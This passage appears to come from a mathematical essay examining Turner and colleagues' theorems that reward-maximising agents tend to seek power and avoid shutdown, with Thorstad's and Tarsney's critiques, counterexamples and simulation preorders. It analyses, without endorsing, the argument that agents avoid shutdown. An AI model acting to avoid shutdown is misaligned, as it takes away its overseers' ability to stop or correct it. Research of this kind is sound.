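Turner and colleagues derive four main results from this argument. In the table, "the options after $a$" means the visit distributions of policies that take action $a$ whenever the agent is at $s$.

| Result | Required copy | Side condition | Conclusion, for most reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F_{nd}(s')$ | none | $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ |
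| Proposition 6.9, part 1 | the options after $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$ | the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$ | $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$ |
| Proposition 6.9, part 2 | the same | from $s$, the agent can reach the states that follow $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of these actions or an equivalent one | $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ |
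| Proposition 6.12 | the long-run distributions at $s$ contain a copy of the non-dominated ones at $s'$ | none | $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ at $\gamma = 1$ |
| Theorem 6.13 | a set $D$ of long-run distributions contains a copy of a set $D'$ | the other non-dominated long-run distributions share no states with those in $D$ or $D'$ | $D$ is at least as likely as $D'$ to include an optimal choice for average reward |

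Each result also has a strict version, which says that the reverse claim is false if the larger set contains a non-dominated option outside the copy. For Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, this holds at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

The side condition in the first part of Proposition 6.9 is there because the options after $a'$ include only policies that take $a'$ every time the agent is at $s$. If the agent could return to $s$, it might take a different action the second time, and the list of options would omit that possibility even though POWER accounts for it.

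The side condition of Theorem 6.13 rules out interference from a third option. Suppose an agent at $\ell_1$ can stay, alternate with $\ell_2$ or enter shutdown, and it wants the highest average reward. Staying at $\ell_1$ and being in shutdown are copies of each other, but they aren't optimal equally often. When we assign rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 to the three states in all six possible ways, shutdown is best three times, staying twice and alternating once. Alternating spends half its time at $\ell_1$, so it competes more closely with staying than with shutdown. The theorem doesn't apply here because alternating and staying share a state. If we put staying and alternating together in $D$, no third option remains and the theorem applies. An option in $D$ is then best three times, as is shutdown. With 0.4 in place of 0.6, an option in $D$ is best four times and shutdown twice.

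In the eight-state world, going right meets all the conditions when compared with going left. The involution swaps the two entrances as well as the states behind them. Going right also offers the option of staying at $r_2$, and going left has no equivalent option. So for most reward functions, going right leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal.

Going right need not be optimal more than half the time, because "most" refers to a comparison between two options and the agent here has three. With independent uniform rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, going right is optimal with probability about 0.47, going left with probability 0.29 and entering shutdown with probability 0.24.

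Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown whenever they have other states to stay in. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the "game over" screen is a single state that the player cannot leave, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. The result applies to reward functions in general, not to Pac-Man's own score in particular.

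How much we can infer about a real agent from this containment depends on how the agent's reward function was chosen. Counting the reward functions in an orbit weights them equally, but designers do not choose among them at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one in the orbit that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will seek power in this way.

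### Several copies

If $B$ contains a single copy of $A$, this guarantees only that at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million involutions would guarantee more than one does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that they can. Suppose each reward function favouring $A$ has $n$ relabelled versions favouring $B$, and all these versions are different, even when they come from different reward functions. Then every orbit has at least $n$ times as many members favouring $B$ as favouring $A$.

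A simplified Pac-Man illustrates this. It has three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and death is best in two of them. In each of those two cases, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives a case in which surviving is best. The four resulting cases are all different, so surviving is best twice as often as dying. The same ratio appears in the eight-state world, where going right offers two copies of shutdown, at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and is optimal exactly twice as often with independent uniform rewards.

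The requirement that the versions differ is essential. Exactly ten involutions carry $F(\ell_1)$ into $F(r_1)$. All of them swap $\ell_1$ with $r_1$ and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$, and they differ only in how they permute the four states the agent cannot reach from either side. Despite these differences, the vote between $r_1$ and $\ell_1$ is still two to two when the reward is 1 on a single state.

The result does not require the agent to choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making procedure retargetable if changing its parameters in this way changes which outcomes it selects. One example is a learning algorithm that tries five first moves in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and then picks the one that seems best. Across its parameter settings, it favours the other four moves over climbing down the ladder by at least four to one. A procedure that always climbs down is not retargetable,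 so the result does not apply to it. The result also does not apply to a learning algorithm that explores too little to leave the first room, because changing the rewards outside that room cannot affect what it learns.

### When a graph embedding gives a copy

To look for copies in a deterministic MDP, we can draw the states as points and the possible moves as arrows. Suppose we can give each state reachable from $s'$ a distinct partner reachable from $s$, with $s'$ paired to $s$, so that every arrow between two states corresponds to an arrow between their partners. This pairing, called a graph embedding, turns every path from $s'$ into a path from $s$ that visits the partner states at the same times, so it maps $F(s')$ into $F(s)$.

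If the two regions have no states in common, we can turn the embedding into an involution by swapping each state with its partner and leaving the rest alone, which gives a copy. If the regions overlap, this works only if, whenever the partner of $u$ is $v$ and $v$ has a partner of its own, that partner is $u$. A shared state can be its own partner. For example, if two entrances lead to the same hall, we can swap the entrances and leave the hall as it is.

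The problem appears in a ring of three rooms, where the agent has no choices and always moves from room A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Shifting every label one place around the ring preserves all the moves, so the region reachable from any room embeds in the region reachable from any other. But these regions are all the same three rooms, and the embedding is not an involution because it sends A to B and then B to C rather than back to A. Swapping two labels would be an involution, but it would reverse the direction of the ring.

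With $\gamma = 0.5$, POWER in the three rooms is as follows.

| Reward of 1 on | POWER at A | POWER at B | POWER at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| room A | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.571 |
| room B | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| room C | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.143 |

Room B beats room A by two votes to one, because an agent reaches both A and C sooner from B than from A. For the same reason, C beats B and A beats C, so majority voting ranks the rooms in a circle, although they differ only in name and the agent has no choices in any of them. If we allowed arbitrary relabellings, each room's future would contain a copy of every other's, and the claim about most reward functions would be false even in this simple deterministic world.

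### The copy relation is not an order

Requiring involutions keeps the claim about majorities true, but the resulting relation is not transitive. For example, suppose three states each have a single action that leads to rooms A, B and C with the probabilities below, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters.

| Lottery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l$ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $l'$ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
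| $m$ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Swapping A with B turns $l$ into $l'$, and swapping A with C turns $l'$ into $m$. If we also swap the starting states, each swap gives a copy in both directions. But the only relabelling that turns $l$ into $m$ sends A to B, B to C and C to A. This is not an involution, so neither of these two states contains a copy of the other.

The votes show the same problem. Let the reward be 1 on a single room, so that POWER equals the probability of reaching that room. A reward on A favours $l$ over $l'$, a reward on B favours $l'$, and a reward on C leaves them tied, so the vote is one to one. The vote between $l'$ and $m$ is also one to one, with a tie when the reward is on B. But $m$ beats $l$ by two to one, because it gives a higher chance of reaching each of B and C.

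$m$ doesn't have more POWER than $l$ in general either. If the reward is 1 on two rooms and 0 on the third, $l$ has more POWER for two of the three permutations of that reward, and $m$ has more for the other. Neither state has at least as much POWER as the other for most reward functions, although each ties with $l'$ in every orbit. So even the relation "at least as much POWER for most reward functions" isn't transitive, whether or not we can find a copy.

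Turner and colleagues warn of a related difficulty in their example. Their results show that, for most distributions, $\ell_1$ has at least as much POWER as shutdown, and that, for most distributions, $r_1$ has at least as much as $\ell_1$. But the two comparisons need not hold for the same distributions. In this case, $r_1$ also contains a copy of shutdown's only option, by a direct swap of the two states, so $r_1$ can be compared with shutdown without going through $\ell_1$. The lotteries $l$ and $m$ have no such direct swap.

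We could make the relation transitive by allowing any number of swaps in succession. For sets of lotteries, this would allow every relabelling and bring back the false majorities, because any relabelling, including the one that turns $l$ into $m$, can be carried out by two successive involutions.

### Tarsney's version

Tarsney's third notion of power, permuted inclusion, allows any relabelling of the outcomes. One situation confers at least as much power as another if its set of lotteries contains the other's after some relabelling. In Proposition 3 of his 2025 paper, Tarsney claims that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is then at least as likely to choose the first situation as the second. This should hold for any distribution over utility functions that treats all outcomes alike and meets his two other conditions.

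The lotteries $l$ and $m$ are a counterexample. Each is a permutation of the other, so the proposition implies that the agent is equally likely to choose either. Suppose the agent almost always has a utility close to 1 for one outcome, chosen at random, and close to 0 for the other two. With small probability, its utilities are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so they have some chance of being close to any possible utility function. This distribution meets all of Tarsney's conditions, but the agent chooses $m$ about two-thirds of the time.

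The proof wrongly assumes that a set of lotteries beats its permuted version exactly as often as it loses to it. If $L$ is a set of lotteries and $\pi$ is a permutation, treating outcomes alike ensures that $L$ beats $\pi L$ as often as $\pi L$ beats $\pi\pi L$. The second comparison is the reverse of the first only if $\pi\pi L = L$, which always holds when $\pi$ is an involution but can fail for other permutations. If the definition is restricted to involutions, the swap argument proves Proposition 3.

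The same counterexample applies to Proposition 4, which concerns permuted interiority. One situation ranks above another in this sense if its lotteries contain a permuted version of the other's in their interior, and Tarsney claims that a random agent is then strictly more likely to choose it. Suppose the first situation offers every lottery whose probabilities are within 0.01 of those in $l$, and the second offers only $m$. The first ranks higher because its interior contains $l$, a permutation of $m$. But the first situation's best chances of B and C are about 0.34 and 0.18, well below the 1/2 and 1/3 that $m$ offers, so the agent still chooses $m$ about two-thirds of the time. The proof of Proposition 4 relies on Proposition 3, and restricting the definition to involutions repairs Proposition 4 too.

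Tarsney points out that permuted inclusion does not make the agent strictly more likely to choose the larger set. In his example, going up gives the lottery $l$, while going down gives a choice between $l'$ and a lottery with probabilities (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns $l$ into $l'$, so going down offers a copy of the other branch and one more lottery. All the lotteries give the third outcome a probability of 1/6, so the agent's choice depends only on which of the first two outcomes it prefers. It goes up if it prefers the first and down if it prefers the second, and these cases are equally likely. The additional lottery makes going down better for an agent that prefers the second outcome, but that agent would have gone down anyway. The example uses a swap, so the problem with Proposition 3 does not affect it.

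### Averages that treat all states alike

Arbitrary relabellings cause no trouble if we compare average values and not the number of reward functions that favour each state. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution that is permutation-invariant, meaning that relabelling the states leaves it unchanged. For any set of visit distributions $X$ and any relabelling $\phi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[v_{\phi X}(R)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[v_X(\phi^{-1} R)] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[v_X(R)].$$

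The first step moves the relabelling from the visits to the rewards, and the second holds because $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same. If another set $Y$ contains $\phi X$, the average for $Y$ is at least as high as the average for $X$. The argument does not require $\phi$ to be an involution.

Two states can have the same average value even if one does better under more placements of the reward. The lotteries $l$ and $m$ are an example. When a reward of 1 is placed on one room at a time, $m$ beats $l$ by 1/6 in two cases and falls short by 1/3 in one, so their averages are equal. The three rooms in the ring also have the same POWER under any permutation-invariant distribution.

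Containment after any relabelling is transitive, because we can apply one relabelling after another. It also cannot produce a circular ranking. If each set in a circle contained a relabelled copy of the next, at least one of them strictly, then some set would strictly contain a relabelled copy of itself. Repeating that relabelling eventually restores the original labels, so the set would strictly contain itself, which is impossible.

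POWER satisfies the weak dominance axiom under arbitrary relabellings if the reward distribution is permutation-invariant and visits are counted from the next step. It satisfies the strict form if, in addition, the extra option is non-dominated and the distribution gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of reward functions within some range. In Tarsney's example, with independent uniform utilities, the average optimal utility is 0.5 for going up and about 0.528 for going down. An agent is equally likely to choose either branch, but agents that go down gain more from their choice.

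This version of the axiom rules out POWER for many other distributions, including any that reward only shutdown. It suits a measure of power meant to ignore what the states are, but not one meant to reflect which goals are likely. It also depends on how the MDP divides the world into states, because a distribution that treats all states alike gives more weight to the parts of the world that the MDP divides into more states.

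## Does the copy relation survive randomness and redescribed states?

In the two-door example, the agent reaches its chosen room with probability 0.9 from $s$ and 0.8 from $s'$. Relabelling moves visit counts between states but can't change their values, so neither state's set of visit distributions contains a copy of the other's. The theorems of Turner and colleagues therefore don't apply, although $s$ is clearly the better state. If we place a reward of 1 on each of the five states in turn, $s$ has more POWER than $s'$ in two cases and the same POWER in the other three.

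### Copies in the convex hull

The remedy is the same as for lotteries. An agent at $s$ can match the less reliable doors by choosing between its own doors at random. If we swap $s$ with $s'$ and leave the rooms unchanged, every visit distribution available at $s'$ becomes a mixture of those available at $s$. We can call this a hull copy.

The swap proof still works for hull copies. It requires only that no option in the relabelled smaller set earns more than the best option in the larger set, which holds because a mixture never earns more than the best option in it.

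Hull copies help only when the better-placed agent has the more reliable actions, because an agent can add noise to its actions but cannot remove it. Suppose state $u$ has one door to room A and one to room B. Each door leads to its intended room with probability 0.9 and to the other room otherwise. State $w$ has two similar doors to rooms C and D, and a third door that always leads to room E.

| Reliability of the doors to C and D | Does $w$ contain a copy of $u$'s options? |
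|---|---|
| 0.95 | only in the convex hull |
| 0.90 | yes, an ordinary copy |
| 0.89 | no |

The middle row shows that randomness is compatible with ordinary copies if it follows the same pattern in both places. In the last row, a difference of 0.01 outweighs an extra door.

### A ghost that moves at random

Turner and colleagues base their claim that average-reward agents tend to avoid immediate death in Pac-Man on a corollary about states where an agent can remain forever. If the agent can guarantee ending up in either of two such states, then for most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than a given one of them is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it.

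A critic of the paper objected in an online discussion that this depends on the ghosts being predictable. Suppose at least one ghost always moves at random, and each state records where all the ghosts are. A player who walks into the nearest ghost ends the game in one particular configuration. A player who survives the next move cannot guarantee any particular final configuration, because the random ghost could be in various places when the game ends. If the game never ends, the player's time is spread over many configurations. A copy of the game-over state requires a long-run distribution that gives a single state a share of 1, and no policy that survives the next move has one.

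Convex hulls don't help here. A mixture gives one state a share of 1 only if every distribution in the mixture does so already.

A small calculation shows that the conclusion itself can fail, not just the proof. Let $g$ be a game-over state. At state $y$, the player chooses between two corners. Each choice leads to one of two final configurations with equal probability, depending on the ghost, and the four configurations are all different. The six states take the rewards −1, −3, −9, −27, −81 and −243 in every possible order. The reward on $y$ doesn't affect POWER at $g$ or $y$, so only the other five matter. Whichever five they are, their 120 orders divide as follows.

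| Rank of the reward at $g$ among the five | Orders with more POWER at $g$ | Orders with more POWER at $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| best | 24 | 0 |
| second | 24 | 0 |
| third | 16 | 8 |
| fourth | 0 | 24 |
| worst | 0 | 24 |
| total | 64 | 56 |

The game-over state $g$ wins the vote, even though the player at $y$ has a choice and can reach four final states. These rewards give heavy weight to the worse outcome of each coin toss, and a player at $g$ faces no coin toss.

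More choices soon reverse the result. For $g$ to win, no choice at $y$ can have two outcomes that are both at least as good as $g$. With three choices of this kind, this holds in at most 46% of the orders, whatever the rewards, and with a thousand, in at most 2.8%. So the conclusion about Pac-Man may well be right even with a random ghost, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

A coarser description of the states might restore the copy. If we ignore the ghost's position and record only the player's corner, the player at $y$ can guarantee reaching either corner, and each is a copy of $g$. But then we no longer consider agents that care where the ghost is. A coarser description can also erase distinctions we need. If a ghost is certain to catch the player eventually and every game-over screen has the same label, then walking into a ghost at once and surviving for a thousand moves have the same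 long-run distribution.

Turner and colleagues write that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets of long-run distributions to future work. They also say that Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 require symmetries that are hard to satisfy, but they expect their long-run results to apply more widely because the environments used in reinforcement learning tend to be regular. For example, if a robot can move reliably between three similar rooms, its long-run distributions divide into three similar groups.

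Turner replied to the critic that the theorems should almost hold in environments with almost the right symmetries. He sketched an argument for rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A small change in the available visit distributions should only slightly change the probability that an action is optimal. An action that is nearly always optimal in the symmetric environment would then still be nearly always optimal after the change, and the same would have to hold for most orbits.

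The last step is sound, but it gives a weaker result than the theorems. If $g$ is better with probability $p$ under uniform rewards, then orbits with a combined probability of at most $2p$ can have a majority for $g$. This limits how many orbits disagree, whereas the theorems rule out disagreement in any orbit. In the two-corner example, $y$ is better with probability 0.62 under uniform rewards, but the orbit in the table still favours $g$.

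### Dreamland

Even without randomness, the results depend on how one divides the world into states. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes this point with Dreamland, the network of harmless states that replaces shutdown in the eight-state world. A large enough Dreamland contains copies of what the agent can do on the left and on the right, so the theorem that previously favoured going right favours entering Dreamland instead.

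Three states are enough for Dreamland, one to match the entrance on the right and two to match the states behind it, provided the agent can also stay where it is. If the agent had to keep moving, no number of states would be enough, because nothing in Dreamland would match staying at $r_1$ forever.

If rewards are independent and uniform and the agent maximises average reward, shutting down is optimal with probability 0.24 in the original world. Entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 0.49 if it has three states and 0.97 if it has a hundred.

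Thorstad sees a dilemma here. If most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to avoid, because an agent that refused to shut down would go there to count sheep instead. He has more sympathy for the reply that a sophisticated agent would value such similar states similarly. But that reply requires discussing how agents actually evaluate states, and most of the theorems could then no longer be used.

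Even if we accept the result, it isn't much of a safety measure. An agent that counts sheep does no useful work, so designers would choose rewards that keep it out of Dreamland. We could then learn little about the agents they build by counting all possible reward functions.

The best reply is to count only differences that matter to the agent. If every state in Dreamland must have the same reward, the probability that entering is optimal returns to 0.24, however many states there are. If the common reward is instead uniform between 0 and 1 and individual states exceed it by at most 0.01, the probability rises by at most 0.01. We can therefore merge nearly identical states into one and apply the theorems to the smaller world, where going right again has the advantage.

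This answers the charge that counting is useless, but Thorstad is still partly right, because someone has to decide which states are alike before counting. The mathematics of copies doesn't settle that question, since it treats a reward function that rewards the first sheep and penalizes the second as just another relabelling.

Thorstad makes a similar point with a moral example. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 ways of assigning these values to the four acts, and listing more crimes would lower that share. But a longer list of crimes does not make him much more likely to commit one. He argues the same holds for an artificial agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning. An agent acts on its own values, so the number of permutations favouring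 another act matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those values.

### Breaking a vase now or later

Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would strictly reduce its options. The critic objected that many reward functions are indifferent to the vase, so nothing stops an optimal agent from breaking it. The critic also objected that if we swap "whole" and "broken" in the description of every state, each reward function that favours a whole vase becomes one that favours a broken vase, which seems to cancel any advantage of keeping the vase whole. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, and that an agent can still break a whole vase later.

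A small model helps separate these claims. An agent walks through the first half of a room and then stays in the second half. It can break a vase as it enters either half but cannot mend it. The model has four states because the vase can be whole or broken in each half. We assign four different rewards to these states in all 24 orders and assume that the agent is patient enough for the second half to matter most.

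| Preferred vase in the second half | Preferred vase in the first half | What the agent does | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole | either | never breaks it | 12 |
| broken | whole | spares it, then breaks it | 6 |
| broken | broken | breaks it at once | 6 |

The agent spares the vase on its first move in 18 of the 24 orders, but the vase is still whole at the end in only 12. So in this model Turner is right about the immediate choice and the critic about the eventual result. Exchanging "whole" and "broken" doesn't cancel the immediate advantage. It turns the six orders in the last row into orders where the agent spares the vase, along with the six in the middle row. The asymmetry arises because the agent can break the vase but cannot mend it.

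The advantage disappears if there is nothing to gain from waiting. Suppose there are only two states, "whole" and "broken", and the agent can break a whole vase at any time. An agent that prefers it broken breaks it at once, and an agent that prefers it whole never does. As many preferences therefore favor breaking the vase as keeping it whole, even though POWER is at least as high with a whole vase as with a broken one for every reward function.

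The objection about indifference is harder to dismiss. Suppose the reward is 1 in the second half of the room and 0 in the first, whatever the state of the vase. There are six ways to place two rewards of 1 on the four states, and only two do not depend on the vase. Indifferent reward functions are therefore a minority in this orbit, but a designer who wants a robot to cross a room is quite likely to write one. If walking around the vase takes an extra step, a robot with that reward breaks the vase. The extra step also removes the copy at discount rates below 1, because the robot settles in the second half one step later.

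### Who decides what counts as a state?

Turner answers the problem of redescription by arguing that a given agent's states are not arbitrary. Engineers decide what the agent observes and which actions it can output, and the environment determines what it observes next. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and the latest action, these facts define a rewardless MDP. Turner treats the number of states that Pac-Man's game-over screen represents as a factual question about how the agent encodes its observations. If the screen represented five googolplex different states, optimal agents would tend to die immediately, but Turner rejects this description because an agent that sees only the screen could not have a reward function that distinguishes all those states.

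Others replied that this only moves the choice to an earlier stage, because someone has to choose among possible interfaces between the agent and its environment. A very coarse version of Pac-Man might have three states, "start", "caught by the ghost" and "live happily ever after", and surviving would then lead to no more options than dying. Designers avoid such coarse descriptions because they want agents that play well, and they avoid very fine ones because they want systems that are simple to use. Reasonable designs may therefore lead to similar conclusions about power, but that has to be checked.

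Turner accepts that there is no unique correct interface. To predict what future agents will do, he would start with beliefs about which interfaces engineers will use and which reward functions they will choose for each. The theory then gives a prediction without further choices. He also finds it plausible that the choice of interface makes little difference in practice, though he does not claim it.

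As an extreme example of how redescribing states can change POWER, suppose we add a complete log of the agent's past actions to every state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state. If the same number of actions is always available, the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere, including after shutdown. POWER is then equal everywhere if rewards are independent and have the same distribution in every state. With two actions, one step left and uniform rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 without the log. With the log, shutdown leads to two different states, one for each action, and its POWER rises to 2/3, the same as that of a state that leads to two rooms.

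Turner and the critic agreed on this calculation but drew different conclusions from it. The critic argued that a log affecting nothing else cannot remove an agent's reasons to avoid shutdown. He added that a log need not be artificial, because in a deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, the state already records almost everything the agent has done. Turner replied that a destroyed agent can no longer affect an ordinary record, such as a security camera's, but could still affect this log. He also pointed out that rewards in the original world correspond to rewards that ignore the log, and that for those rewards avoiding shutdown is as useful as before. Avoiding shutdown loses its advantage only if rewards can depend on the log itself, because one can then easily write a reward for any sequence of actions.

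This suggests a distinction between POWER and the copy relation. If we add the log and keep the same distribution over reward functions, all of which ignore the log, POWER stays the same at every state. But the vote over an orbit can change, because relabelling the new states produces reward functions that depend on the log. A claim about "most reward functions" therefore always depends on the list of states. For an artificial agent, engineers may have fixed that list. But an AI system computes a measure of human power like Heitzig and Potham's from its own world model, so the list would come from the AI system and not from the people whose power it measures.

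## What does the simulation preorder from formal verification add?

The definitions so far compare the sets of futures available from each state. Simulation compares two states one move at a time. State $t$ simulates state $s$ if an agent at $t$ can match every move available at $s$ with one that leads to a state with the same outcome label, from which it can keep matching. An outcome label describes only the features of a state that we treat as relevant.

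If $t$ simulates $s$, then $t$ is at least as good a starting point as $s$ for any goal that depends only on labels. Simulation also takes into account when an agent has to make its choices, which visit distributions leave out. A computer can quickly check whether one state simulates another, but the result depends heavily on the labels someone has to choose first.

### Programs that imitate other programs

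The computer scientist Robin Milner introduced simulation in a handwritten 1970 memo, which decomposition.al's *where simulation came from* (2025) describes. Programmers often store data in an awkward form to save time or memory, while thinking of it in a more natural one. Milner wanted to state precisely how the program they write imitates the ideal program they have in mind. Milner's *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs* (1971) defines a relation that is a quasi-ordering, meaning that every program simulates itself and the relation is transitive. To prove that one program simulates another, one lists the pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair separately.

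The simplest setting has labelled states joined by arrows, with no probabilities. A relation between states is a simulation if every pair $(s,t)$ in it meets two conditions:

- $s$ and $t$ have the same label;
- for every arrow from $s$ to a state $x$, there is an arrow from $t$ to some state $y$ such that the relation also contains $(x,y)$.

State $t$ simulates $s$ if some simulation contains the pair $(s,t)$.

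*The Complexity of Simulation and Matrix Multiplication* (Cairo and Rizzi, 2018) presents the same definition as a game. Alice has a token on $s$ and Bob has one on $t$. Alice moves her token along an arrow, Bob replies by moving his, and they continue for as long as they can. Alice wins if the two tokens are ever on states with different labels. State $t$ simulates $s$ exactly when Alice cannot force a win. Since Alice sees each of Bob's replies before she moves again, Bob must choose replies that let him match any moves she might still make.

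### Matching two distributions

In an MDP, an action leads to a probability distribution over next states, so Bob has to match a whole distribution. Jonsson and Larsen extended simulation to probabilistic systems in 1991. Segala and Lynch later extended it to systems with both chance and choice. Their main idea was to relate distributions over states instead of individual states, as Zhang and Pang (2010) explain in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*.

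Write $x \preceq y$ for "$y$ simulates $x$". Let $\mu$ be the one-step law of some action at $s$, and let $\nu$ be a mixture of the one-step laws at $t$. A weight function $w$ splits the probability in $\mu$ into pieces and assigns each piece to a state that $\nu$ can reach:

$$\sum_y w(x,y) = \mu(x), \qquad \sum_x w(x,y) = \nu(y), \qquad w(x,y) > 0 \text{ only if } x \preceq y.$$

The first two conditions require the pieces to add up to the two distributions. The third allows probability to be assigned only to a state that simulates the one it came from. State $t$ simulates $s$ if the two have the same label and, for every one-step law at $s$, some mixture of the laws at $t$ matches it through a weight function.

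*Flow Faster* (Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes strong simulation, which requires a single matching action, from strong probabilistic simulation, which allows a mixture of actions. It also requires the matching actions to have the same name. In an MDP each action name has only one law at a given state, so mixing actions of the same name changes nothing. We therefore need to ignore action names, as *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) does.

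In the two-door example, we label $s$ and $s'$ "hallway" and the rooms "A" and "B". An agent at $s$ can match door A at $s'$ with the same mixture of doors as before, with weights 0.8 on the pair (A, A) and 0.2 on (B, B). Door B works the same way, so $s$ simulates $s'$, but $s'$ does not simulate $s$. Without mixtures, neither state would simulate the other.

Weight functions matter more when one next state can simulate another but not the reverse. Suppose two porches, $u$ and $v$, lead to the hallway, and each has one action and the label "porch". From $u$ the agent arrives at $s'$ with probability 0.6 and at $s$ with probability 0.4. From $v$ the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. The following weights show that $v$ simulates $u$.

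| | $s'$, reached from $v$ (0.3) | $s$, reached from $v$ (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| $s'$, reached from $u$ (0.6) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| $s$, reached from $u$ (0.4) | 0 | 0.4 |

The zero is necessary because $s'$ does not simulate $s$. This is also why $u$ does not simulate $v$. An agent starting from $v$ reaches the better hallway state with probability 0.7, but an agent starting from $u$ has a probability of only 0.4 available to match it.

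### Optimal value never falls

Suppose the reward $r$ depends only on the label $L(x)$ of the current state. We can prove that if $s \preceq t$, then the optimal value of $t$ is at least that of $s$.

Let $V_n(x)$ be the highest expected discounted reward that an agent starting at $x$ can collect in $n$ steps, with $V_0(x) = 0$. Then

$$V_{n+1}(s) = r(L(s)) + \gamma \max_{\mu} \sum_x \mu(x) V_n(x),$$

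where the maximum is over the one-step laws at $s$. Assume that we have already shown $V_n(x) \le V_n(y)$ whenever $x \preceq y$, which is trivially true for $n = 0$. Let $\mu$ be the best law at $s$, and let $\nu$ and $w$ be the mixture and weight function that match it at $t$. Then

$$\sum_x \mu(x)V_n(x) = \sum_{x,y} w(x,y)V_n(x) \le \sum_{x,y} w(x,y)V_n(y) = \sum_y \nu(y)V_n(y).$$

The inequality holds because $w$ is positive only where $y$ simulates $x$. A mixture is never better than the best law in it, and $s$ and $t$ earn the same reward now because they have the same label. So $V_{n+1}(s) \le V_{n+1}(t)$. As $n$ grows, these values approach the optimal values, which completes the proof.

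The argument works for every discount rate and for both positive and negative rewards. It also works when the current state's reward is included, although including the current state made containment of visit distributions impossible when every state counted as a separate outcome. Any average of optimal value over label-based rewards therefore satisfies the weak dominance axiom under simulation.

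The proof also gives the better-placed agent a strategy: keep track of an imaginary agent that started at the other state. From porch $v$, for example, the agent reaches $s$ with probability 0.7, and the table matches 0.3 of this to $s'$. When it arrives at $s$, it therefore pretends with probability 3/7 that it is at $s'$, and then mixes its doors to imitate the less reliable ones. This lets it reproduce the distribution over entire label sequences of any policy from $u$, so the result also covers goals that depend on the history of labels, such as visiting room A before room B.

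The imitating agent relies on a private memory to imitate. Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) prove in *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* that, for any policy with such memory, some policy that looks only at past states and labels gives every label sequence the same probability as the original policy does.

### Early and late choices

The converse of the value result is false, because one state can be at least as good as another for every reward based on labels and still not simulate it.

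From a state called Early, the agent must enter either a corridor that leads only to room A or one that leads only to room B. From a state called Late, it enters a corridor that leads to both rooms and picks one at the end. We label both starting states "start", all three corridors "corridor", and the rooms "A" and "B".

Both states allow the same two label sequences, and the agent can mix them in any proportion. For any reward that depends on the label, the optimal value from either state is

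$$r(\text{start}) + \gamma\, r(\text{corridor}) + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\max\{r(A), r(B)\}.$$

Late simulates Early, because an agent in the shared corridor can do whatever an agent in either of the two separate corridors can do. But Early does not simulate Late. In the game, Alice moves from Late into the shared corridor, and Bob has to enter one of the two separate corridors. Alice then goes to the room that Bob can no longer reach. Mixing does not help Bob, because neither of his corridors simulates Alice's.

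The difference doesn't matter to an agent that knows from the start which room it wants. It does matter if a coin toss determines the goal and the agent learns the result only after its first step. From Late, the agent reaches the right room with probability 1, while from Early it has to guess and succeeds with probability 1/2.

The value proof also covers goals of this kind. The reward can depend on a signal as well as the label, provided that the probability of each signal depends only on earlier signals and labels. The agent at the simulating state receives the same signals as the agent it imitates, so the inequalities still hold.

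POWER, however, assumes that the agent knows its reward function before it acts. If rewards depend only on labels, POWER is therefore the same at Early and Late, which violates the strict dominance axiom under simulation. Whether this is a defect depends on what we want to measure. Late is better for the person in Kreps's theorem, who picks a menu before she knows her tastes, because entering one of Early's separate corridors amounts to picking a menu with one item.

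A result about testing generalizes the connection between simulation and late goals. In *Characterising Testing Preorders for Finite Probabilistic Processes*, Deng, van Glabbeek and colleagues (2008) prove that one finite process simulates another exactly when, on every test, its best chance of passing is at least as high as the other's. A test here is a process that interacts with the one being tested. It may make random choices, and some of its states count as success.

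Their proof uses coin tosses the same way the late goal does. To check that a process satisfies two conditions at once, they build a test that randomly picks one to check. For example, a test can let the process take one step and then toss a coin to decide whether to require action $b$ or action $c$. A process that can still do either passes with probability 1, while a process whose first step leaves only one of them available passes with probability 1/2.

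### Early and late coin tosses

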